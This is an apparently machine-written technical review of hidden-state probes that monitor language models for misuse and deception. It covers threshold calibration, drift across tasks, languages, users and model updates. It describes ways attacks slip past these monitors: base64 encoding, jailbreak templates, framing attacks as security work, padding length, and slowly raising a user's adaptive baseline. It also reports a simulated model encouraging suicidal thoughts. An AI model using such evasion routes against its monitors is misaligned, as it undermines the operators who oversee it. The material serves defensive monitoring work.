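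A threshold set only on benign scores doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it can still fail when the benign prompts change. In Luo and colleagues' test, a threshold set this way on BeaverTails caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, while a correctly placed one would have caught 25%. The old threshold must have been too high for the new data, so an operator would have seen fewer false alarms than planned and might have taken that as a good sign.

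Other studies report a similar split. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe marked 99.28% of cases as ready, although the true share in the tests was between 13% and 29%. Its AUROC was still between 0.65 and 0.76. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos improved accuracy, but only by correcting for the different share of positive cases.

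*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a text-based fake-news classifier. On unfamiliar topics, the classifier still ranked positive cases above negative ones fairly well, but its F1 score collapsed. Most of that loss disappeared when the test data had the same share of positive cases as before. Neither result proves that the false-positive rate changed, since that rate doesn't depend on how common positive cases are. An operator needs to measure the false-positive rate directly on benign inputs from the new task.

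A small threshold error can greatly change how many cases a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for agents that falsify their work. The probe used the hidden states of one model as it replayed transcripts from another, and its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. If scores fell slightly on a new task, the probe could miss two-thirds of the falsified transcripts it would otherwise catch.

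### Changes of format and wording

A monitor can seem to detect harm when it is only detecting the format of the test prompts. Luo and colleagues encoded harmful prompts in schemes such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, but fell to about 0.51 when they encoded the safe ones too. A simple statistic on the mix of characters, computed without a language model, could separate the encoded prompts from the plain ones almost perfectly.

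The same mistake is easy to make with more common formats, such as the tweets in OffensEval. Testing each format with both harmful and benign examples avoids it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts with the usual random split and by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. Random splits made them look better by 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), because the detectors had been trained on examples from every dataset. An operator can similarly leave out one task at a time when training the probe and setting the threshold, then test on that task.

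Rewording can also make a monitor miss attacks while barely changing the scores of harmless requests. Luo and colleagues wrapped both harmful and harmless requests in common jailbreak templates and set a threshold for 5% false alarms. The measured rate was 5.7%, so the baseline held reasonably well. However, the monitor blocked 42.5% of the wrapped attacks that failed against Llama but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. The exact rate is uncertain with so few successes, but the same pattern appeared with other kinds of score and several other attacks.

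In the Gemini study, the effect of rewording depended on the probe. Publicly known jailbreak tricks raised the plain linear probe's miss rate on attacks from 13.69% to 70.48%. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the same prompts, fewer than without the tricks. But it missed 42.46% when another model rewrote the attacks as stories.

Some probes still work well when the wording changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe that detects when a model mixes up which facts belong to which person or thing. On all six models, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did after changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting information. With two changes at once, it did so on five. These results are encouraging for the probe's ranking of cases, but they don't show how many false alarms an operator would get from a fixed threshold.

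### One baseline, one per task, or an adjusted score

If benign scores differ between tasks, the operator can keep one pooled threshold, set one for each task, or adjust each score for its task before applying a common threshold. No one seems to have directly compared these options for hidden-state monitors, so the choice depends mostly on arithmetic and related evidence.

Suppose 90% of benign requests are ordinary, with a mean score of 0, and 10% concern security, with a mean score of 1.5. Scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Attacks have a mean score of 4 and the same standard deviation, whichever task they resemble. A single threshold that flags 1% of all benign requests would then be about 2.89. Separate thresholds that each flag 1% of their group would be 2.33 for ordinary requests and 3.83 for security requests.

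| Task | Pooled: false positives | Pooled: attacks caught | Separate: false positives | Separate: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 87% | 1% | 95% |
| Security | 8.2% | 87% | 1% | 57% |

The pooled threshold uses all the data and doesn't require telling tasks apart. It also stays the same however an attacker describes the attack. But security users, who make up a tenth of the benign traffic, get about four-fifths of the false alarms. If their share of the traffic grows, the overall false-alarm rate rises too.

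Separate thresholds spread false alarms more evenly among benign users, but they catch fewer attacks that look like security work. If the monitor is meant to detect cyberattacks, most attacks probably look like this, so the operator would lose detection where it matters most. In general, the thresholds that catch the most attacks for a fixed number of false alarms don't give every task the same false-positive rate. An operator might reasonably accept a 3% false-positive rate on security questions if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

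Separate thresholds also need a lot of data. With 20 tasks and 5,000 benign prompts for each, the reference set contains 100,000 prompts. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide for users of a commercial prompt filter, sensibly advises setting the threshold on one's own traffic and suggests using 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts. That is enough to catch a badly misplaced threshold, but even if none of the 100 benign prompts is flagged, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%.

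A task may need its own probe as well as its own threshold. Natarajan and colleagues trained deception probes with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset, where models were under pressure to contradict facts they knew, the default probe scored 0.374, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking.

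The 0.797 figure is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe by its test results. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that the hidden states contained information about deception and that the general probes picked up the wrong signal. But few operators will have labelled examples of deception for every task.

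The third option is to convert each score into the false-positive rate it would imply for the prompt's task. Cisco's *consistent security model deployment with fpr calibration* describes a conversion of this kind, designed to give thresholds the same meaning from one version of a detector to the next. To apply the idea to tasks, an operator could train a small classifier to estimate the probability $\pi_t(x)$ that prompt $x$ belongs to task $t$, and then calculate

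$$r(x) = \sum_t \pi_t(x)\,\frac{1 + c_t(x)}{1 + n_t}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of benign reference prompts for task $t$, and $c_t(x)$ is how many of them score at least as high as $x$. A low $r(x)$ means the score is unusual for the task, so the monitor raises an alarm when $r(x)$ is at or below a limit such as 0.01.

In the two-task example, a score of 3 is high for an ordinary request but not for a security one. If the classifier assigns a 95% probability to the request being ordinary, $r$ is about 0.5% and the monitor raises an alarm. If the probability is only 70%, $r$ is about 2.1% and there is no alarm. $r$ changes gradually with this probability, whereas with separate thresholds a small change in the classifier's output could move the threshold from 2.33 to 3.83.

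The adjustment fails for tasks with little data. With 50 reference prompts, the fraction can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so a prompt that clearly belongs to that task would never raise an alarm at a 1% limit. The operator could use the pooled scores for such tasks until more prompts arrive. The classifier can also be wrong, and a request from a new task will still get probabilities for the old ones. It makes sense to check the whole system's false-positive rate on fresh benign prompts instead of assuming it matches the 1% limit.

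Attackers can exploit both separate thresholds and adjusted scores. In the example, describing an attack as security training lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 57%, even if the probe's score stays the same. Limiting how far the task can raise the threshold would reduce this risk but would cause more false alarms for security users.

Length is easier to handle than task because the operator can count tokens exactly. For a probe that takes the maximum score across tokens, the operator could reasonably set separate thresholds for a few ranges of length. Attackers could still pad a prompt to reach a range with a higher threshold, so a probe whose scores on benign prompts barely change with length is preferable. For tasks, the operator could reasonably start with one threshold for all of them and measure the false-positive rate on each. The operator can then add a separate threshold or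 an adjustment for any task whose rate is clearly too high, provided there are enough benign prompts to set it.

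## Allowing for differences between users and conversations

A monitor can come close to its overall target for false positives while having a much higher false-positive rate for one group of users than for the rest. Suppose 95% of benign users have scores with a mean of 0 and the other 5% have scores with a mean of 1, perhaps because they write in another language. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and send equally many messages per user. A threshold of 2.326 gives the majority a false-positive rate of 1% and the minority 9.2%. The overall rate is only 1.4%, which is within the sampling error of a threshold set on 1,000 prompts, so the operator might not notice a problem.

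Raising the threshold to 2.47, which brings the overall rate back to 1%, barely helps. The majority then has a rate of 0.7% and the minority 7.1%. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) found a similar pattern in deepfake video detectors. With thresholds reset for a 5% overall rate, clips of people who weren't speaking still had more false alarms than clips of people who were. This held for all 16 detectors on one collection of videos and for 15 of the 16 on two others.

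Finding such a problem takes much less data than setting a threshold. A random reference set of 5,000 prompts would include about 250 from the minority, and about 23 of those would raise an alarm instead of the intended 2 or 3. But someone has to label the prompts by group first, and rates for very small groups are too imprecise to be of much use. In the AgentDojo test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.67% overall and 14.29% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. The Slack figure comes from 2 alarms in 14 cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 43%.

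A group with unusually low scores has the opposite problem. If its benign mean is −1, its false-positive rate is only 0.04%. But if attacks average 3 in this group and 4 among other users, the monitor catches 75% of this group's attacks, compared with 95% of everyone else's.

### Language and dialect

Speakers of languages with little text on the web may be a group of this kind. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. They used ten languages with plenty of text to find the line from the average hidden state of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones, then scored each prompt by its position along that line. In most languages, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower in the languages with the least text, so a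 threshold set on the other languages could fit them poorly. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each kind often helped.

A new threshold may not be enough, though. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. They ran one test with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts and another with harmless prompts worded like harmful requests. The table gives the AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B for some of the languages.

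| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts worded like harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor machine translation probably explains part of the Amharic result, but not the whole pattern across languages. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. In Amharic the probe barely separated the two kinds of prompt, so changing the threshold would not fix the problem.

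Neither study reports false-positive rates by language at a fixed threshold, and no other published study of a hidden-state probe seems to. The closest evidence concerns models' confidence in their own decisions. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), the threshold that kept errors among accepted decisions within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, and was 0.52 for English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) advises calibrating each language on a few hundred labelled items. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calibrated a model separately for 51 combinations of language and region, but a simple rule kept errors within 5% in only 3 of them. The most cautious rule did so in 35, but it reduced the median number of cases the model could decide from 257 per 1,000 to 45.

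Some thresholds do carry over from one language to another. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) used a speech model's hidden states to detect when a person had finished talking. Across 20 language pairs, a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one language gave 3.5% to 6.5% in the other. This may be because signs that someone has stopped talking vary less between languages than signs of harmful intent. Another option is to remove the part of the hidden state that identifies the language. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) did this for recorded speech, and thresholds set without data from the target language then detected close to the intended share of patients.

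There is less evidence on dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) extracted a dialect direction from a model's hidden states by comparing paired inputs in African American and Standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. Nobody seems to have measured whether hidden-state probes do the same.

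### Users and business customers

Hidden states also carry information about who is writing. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used only counts of words and letter sequences, and matched the probe's 0.98 on age and reached 0.92 to 0.97 on the other three attributes. Those conversations were synthetic. On more realistic data, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that similar probes mostly had F1 scores below 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

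An operator therefore shouldn't rely on hidden states to sort users into groups. Whether the model infers a user's education or only encodes the user's wording matters little for the baseline, because either could shift benign scores.

Two business customers, such as a bank and a games studio, may also have very different scores on benign requests, but no published study seems to compare false-positive rates between customers, between their system prompts, or between experts and beginners. The operator can easily set a separate threshold for each large customer, because it knows which customer sent each request, and a customer that sends 10,000 requests a day can supply enough benign examples almost immediately. The operator should check that threshold again whenever the customer rewrites its system prompt.

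### Drift from the usual persona

A customer's system prompt may ask the model to play a character, and a long conversation can gradually have the same effect. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from its usual helpful persona. They had three open models answer 240 questions normally and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They then computed a direction in the hidden states:

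$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average hidden state over the model's normal answers, $\bar h_r$ is the average while it fully plays role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. A response's position along $v$ is its score, and a lower score means the model is further from its usual persona.

Lu and colleagues tracked this score in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The score stayed fairly steady in conversations about coding or writing but fell considerably in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous response. Grouping baselines by type of message may therefore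 work better than by turn number.

The score is a useful warning but far from a decisive one. The score after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, with an absolute correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Some characters far from the usual persona, such as an angel, are harmless.

Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes part of the axis as the model's "normal range". The study set the lower limit of this range, $\tau$, at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, which included role-play as well as normal answers. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the model's hidden state $h$ is then adjusted by

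$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

This raises any score below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the others unchanged. It cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the benchmarks tested.

However, the limit is a poor threshold for alarms. Lu and colleagues chose it because it gave the best balance between safety and performance, and it lies close to the average score of normal answers. If those scores are roughly symmetrical, about half of all normal answers fall below the limit and would set off an alarm. So many false alarms would make it useless, although a small correction to the same answers may do no harm.

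The limit also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. The average normal state was above the English limit in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and it tended to be further below in languages with less text on the web. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

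Coding may also be less stable in long sessions than in the 15-turn conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models and found persona changes in long coding sessions, which compressing the conversation history didn't reliably undo. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), an assistant for older adults departed from its intended behaviour in 3% of turns at the start of physical wellness sessions and 38% later on. Both studies measured behaviour rather than hidden states.

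Drift can be common in some kinds of conversation and still be unacceptable. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a user in distress confided in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's score fell slowly until the model encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. If an operator gave emotional conversations their own baseline and set it from typical scores, the monitor would treat much of this decline as normal.

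### When a probe's meaning reverses

A conversation can also change what a probe's score means. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured its success with a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right]$$

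where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the true and false answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that false answers generally score as more factual than true ones.

They then put a conversation before the questions. In one, the model claims to be conscious; in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

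The reversal can also happen in short conversations and in ones the model didn't write. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed.

These were a few deliberately strange conversations, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a misuse probe. The result still matters in practice, because a separate threshold for late turns can't fix a reversed ranking. An operator can insert inputs with known labels at several points in stored conversations and check that the probe still ranks them correctly. Some of these inputs should be about the conversation's topic, since general questions would not have revealed the problem here. Missed attacks in the Gemini study's multi-turn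 tests are another reason to test whole conversations.

### Shared, group and personal baselines

The operator can use a single baseline for all users, a separate one for each group or each user, or a combination of these. As with baselines for different tasks, there are no direct comparisons of these options, so this section relies on the two-group example.

A shared baseline gives the minority a 9.2% false-positive rate, and a separate threshold of 3.326 would lower that to 1%. How many more attacks the monitor would then miss depends on how the minority's attacks score. If they average 4, like everyone else's, the share caught falls from 95% to 75%. If the group's language raises all its scores by 1, its attacks average 5 and the monitor catches 95% of them at the higher threshold. The operator therefore needs some harmful examples from the group as well as benign ones. *Harm Is Behavioural,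 Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) similarly recommends measuring both kinds of error for each language and dialect.

Group thresholds also require enough benign examples per group (at least 299 for a 1% limit with 95% confidence) and a reliable way to assign users to groups. Language is easy to detect, but an attacker can switch to the language with the weakest monitoring more easily than they can fake a customer account.

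Few users send enough messages to set a reliable threshold for them alone. With 200 messages and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.12% to 2.75%. Even using the highest score as the threshold gives only 87% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%.

A user's average score is much easier to estimate. With 200 independent messages, its standard error is only 0.07. Partial pooling uses this average but pulls it toward the average for all users, more strongly when there are fewer messages:

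$$m_u = \mu + \frac{n_u\tau_u^2}{n_u\tau_u^2+\sigma^2}\,(\bar s_u-\mu)$$

Here $\bar s_u$ is the average of the user's $n_u$ scores, $\mu$ is the average over all users, $\tau_u^2$ is the variance between users' true averages, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one user's scores. In the two-group example, $\mu$ is 0.05, $\tau_u^2$ is 0.0475 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The operator adds 2.326 to $m_u$ to get the user's threshold. The table shows results for a minority user whose average score so far is 1.

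| Messages so far | Weight on the user's own average | Threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.38 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 32% | 2.68 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 70% | 3.04 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 90% | 3.24 | 1.3% |

The method assumes that users have different average scores but that their scores vary around those averages in the same way. A user who sends mostly routine questions and an occasional security question would violate that assumption. An operator can apply the same formula to small customers or rare languages, where a wrong average matters less because no single person controls the average.

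Any baseline that adapts to one user can also adapt to misuse. Suppose the operator resets a user's threshold after every 200 messages to 2.326 above their average score. If the user raises their average by 0.5 in each block of 200, the monitor flags only 3.4% of their messages. After eight increases, the average has risen from 0 to 4, the same as a typical attack. The shared threshold of 2.326 would now flag 95% of the user's messages, but the personal one still flags 3.4%. Partial pooling only slows this drift. The operator could prevent it by setting a firm limit on how far a personal threshold can rise above the shared one, or by updating the baseline only with messages that a reviewer has checked.

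Personal baselines also raise privacy questions, especially if they store hidden states. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations to learn to compress a conversation into a short vector. Linear probes could read from this vector the gender, education and continent that the model had inferred for the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that demographic details a user gives at the start of a conversation mostly remain readable in later hidden states. A stored set of vectors could therefore serve as a profile of the user. Partial pooling needs only each user's message count and average score, which reveal much less, but a high average on a cyberattack probe is still sensitive information, even for a customer who has done nothing wrong.

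## What model updates do to a frozen probe's ranking

An operator can fix a misplaced threshold after an update only if the probe still scores harmful inputs above benign ones. To check this, researchers train a probe on the old model, freeze it, and measure its AUROC on the updated model's hidden states for the same prompts.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four monitors detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. Duan calls the XSTest monitor "refusal-compliance", but its labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refused it. Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers, and Duan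 trained it five times on different subsets of the data.

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. All seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or a variant of it. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $B$ has 16 columns, as in Duan's LoRA adapters, the correction has about 131,000 learned numbers, while $W$ has 16.8 million. Duan used one adapter for following general instructions, one for refusing harmful requests and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into $W$ in advance. The seventh update was QLoRA, which trains the adapter on top of a 4-bit quantized model. Duan used it only for the refusal adapter.

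Three kinds of quantized model were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (standard library) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
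| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the ranking, while fine-tuning often damaged it. Duan suggests that this is because quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is not. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the weight change itself, not from how the server applies it.

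The percentages are less precise than the number of combinations suggests. The five training runs share most of their data, and merging an adapter makes the same update as adding it on, so all 1,680 fine-tuning results come from eight fine-tuned models. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both Gemma and Qwen, but a different set of adapters could easily change the 43% figure.

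### Which monitors lost most

The four monitors differed almost as much as the updates did. Duan pools all the updates in each monitor's rate, which hides how badly fine-tuning affected some monitors. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantization, so we can work out each monitor's rate for fine-tuning alone. The ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about how those 16 drops divide among three of the monitors.

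| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probes are fragile. First, they depend on fine details, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept like harm. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't explain most of the large drops. Those two updates account for 120 of the 420 fine-tuning results for this monitor, and even if all 120 were large drops, at least 75% of the other 300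 were too.

The personal-information probes also started with the lowest AUROC, which partly explains why they produced 179 of the 231 results below 0.70. A probe that starts at 0.85 reaches 0.70 after a drop of only 0.15.

After a model update, a frozen probe's detection rate at a low false-positive rate may fall by more than its AUROC. The median share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points, while the median AUROC fell by 0.024. The 10-point figure is very rough because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate corresponds to one or two of them.

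### How a signal can move without disappearing

A lower AUROC could mean that fine-tuning erased the information the probe relied on, or that it moved the information to a different direction in the hidden state. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models for 42 combinations. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had usually moved.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose benign hidden states centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The probe's score is the first coordinate. If an update rotates the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$, the harmful centre moves to $(3\cos\theta, 3\sin\theta)$, but the frozen probe still uses only the first coordinate. If both groups follow bell curves,

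$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A retrained probe can use the new direction.

| Effect of the update | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 30° rotation | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| 60° rotation | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| 90° rotation | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| No rotation, but the centres are only 1 apart | 0.760 | 0.760 |

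In the last row, the update has destroyed part of the signal, and retraining doesn't help.

The loss depends on both the angle and how much the hidden states vary in other directions. Suppose the original hidden states had a standard deviation of 3 in the second direction, and the update rotated all of them by 30°. Some of that larger spread would add noise to the first coordinate, and the frozen probe's AUROC would fall to 0.856, as low as after a 60° rotation in the first case. Probes that read a direction with little variance are vulnerable to this, and Duan suspects that personal information may lie along such directions.

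Duan didn't measure any angles, and a retrained probe might succeed by using a different cue. However, Duan also restored the old probes by mapping the new hidden states back to the old coordinates, which fits the idea that the signal moved. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, similarly reports that simple transformations of the hidden states partly explain why probes sometimes transfer poorly from a base model to a fine-tuned one.

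### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos (2026) measured the angle directly in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The study used four base models (models not trained as assistants) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model.

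Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where one harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Each test used kinds of prompt that the probe hadn't seen in training. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, their AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

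These results fit the two-dimensional example, where a 35° rotation lowers the AUROC by only 0.024. If rotation were the only effect, the frozen probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the process doesn't seem to have affected safety in particular.

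A probe can keep its ranking after an update and still perform poorly. On the separate prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. That signal may survive an update more easily than a subtler one would.

Probes for truth also transfer well. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the chat version. Across six sets of statements, these probes ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on the chat version.

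The direction associated with refusing a request changed much more. When Du and colleagues removed the chat model's own refusal direction from its hidden states, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model lowered the share only to 95%. This experiment tested whether a direction controls the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a probe along the old direction would rank prompts. It does suggest operators should be more careful with a probe for something that post-training deliberately changes.

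These successors all started from the weights of the model the probe was trained on. But Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and hidden-state size but no shared training. On trivia questions, the transferred probes did no better than chance. A new release built on a new base model will therefore probably need a new probe, or a method that makes the two models' hidden states comparable.

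### Why fine-tuning losses differ between studies

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment with two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the mean change in the frozen probes' AUROC across the six layers that Duan used.

| Update | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | −0.023 | −0.003 |
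| 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |

Fine-tuning again damaged the probe's ranking more than quantization did. Quantization still caused some loss in the smaller model, mostly at a single layer. An operator using that layer would have seen a much larger loss than the average.

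QLoRA looked worse than LoRA in Duan's results, but the LoRA average covered three adapters and the QLoRA average only one. Here, both methods trained the model to refuse, and neither was consistently worse. Doubling the number of examples didn't consistently increase the loss either, so the amount of fine-tuning data is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

These losses are surprisingly large, given that the XSTest probes were the most stable in Duan's study. Part of the difference arises because Duan's median of −0.005 includes quantization and doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases were, whereas Bakker and Louizos report means for each update. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since at most 12% of Duan's fine-tuning results for this monitor were large drops. The refusal training also used different data and perhaps different settings, and may have changed the models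 more. Updates described as "refusal fine-tuning" can evidently damage the same kind of probe by very different amounts.

A small adapter did more damage than DeepSeek's much heavier distillation, which is also puzzling. Shire and Kim, too, found almost no change in ranking. They and Tsatsos chose the layer where probes worked best and mostly averaged over several tokens. Duan read only the last token and included results from all six layers, whether or not an operator would have chosen them.

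A well-chosen layer and some averaging may therefore make a probe more stable. But Duan found losses at most layers, with the worst QLoRA damage near the middle, where operators usually place their probes, which is some evidence against layer choice helping. No study seems to have varied these choices one at a time.

The input format could also matter, because Tsatsos used raw text and Duan used chat-formatted prompts. In a partial test of this, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained truth probes on raw text in Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned the models on invented documents. On Qwen, the frozen probes' average AUROC for separating true from false statements fell by about 0.02 on raw text but by 0.08 in chat use without a system prompt. On Llama, it fell by about 0.04 in both cases. Tests on raw text may therefore understate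 how much probes degrade in chat use for some models.

### When the update changes what the model believes

The documents in that experiment were designed to give the models unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves, and mentioned invented companies and people as if they were real. Nutter and colleagues then applied the truth probes to statements about whether various things exist. Some of these things were real, such as penicillin, while others came from well-known fiction or were made up for the study.

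Before fine-tuning, the probe on Qwen separated real things from the others with an AUROC of 0.84. Afterwards, the average AUROC was 0.65. On Llama, the AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

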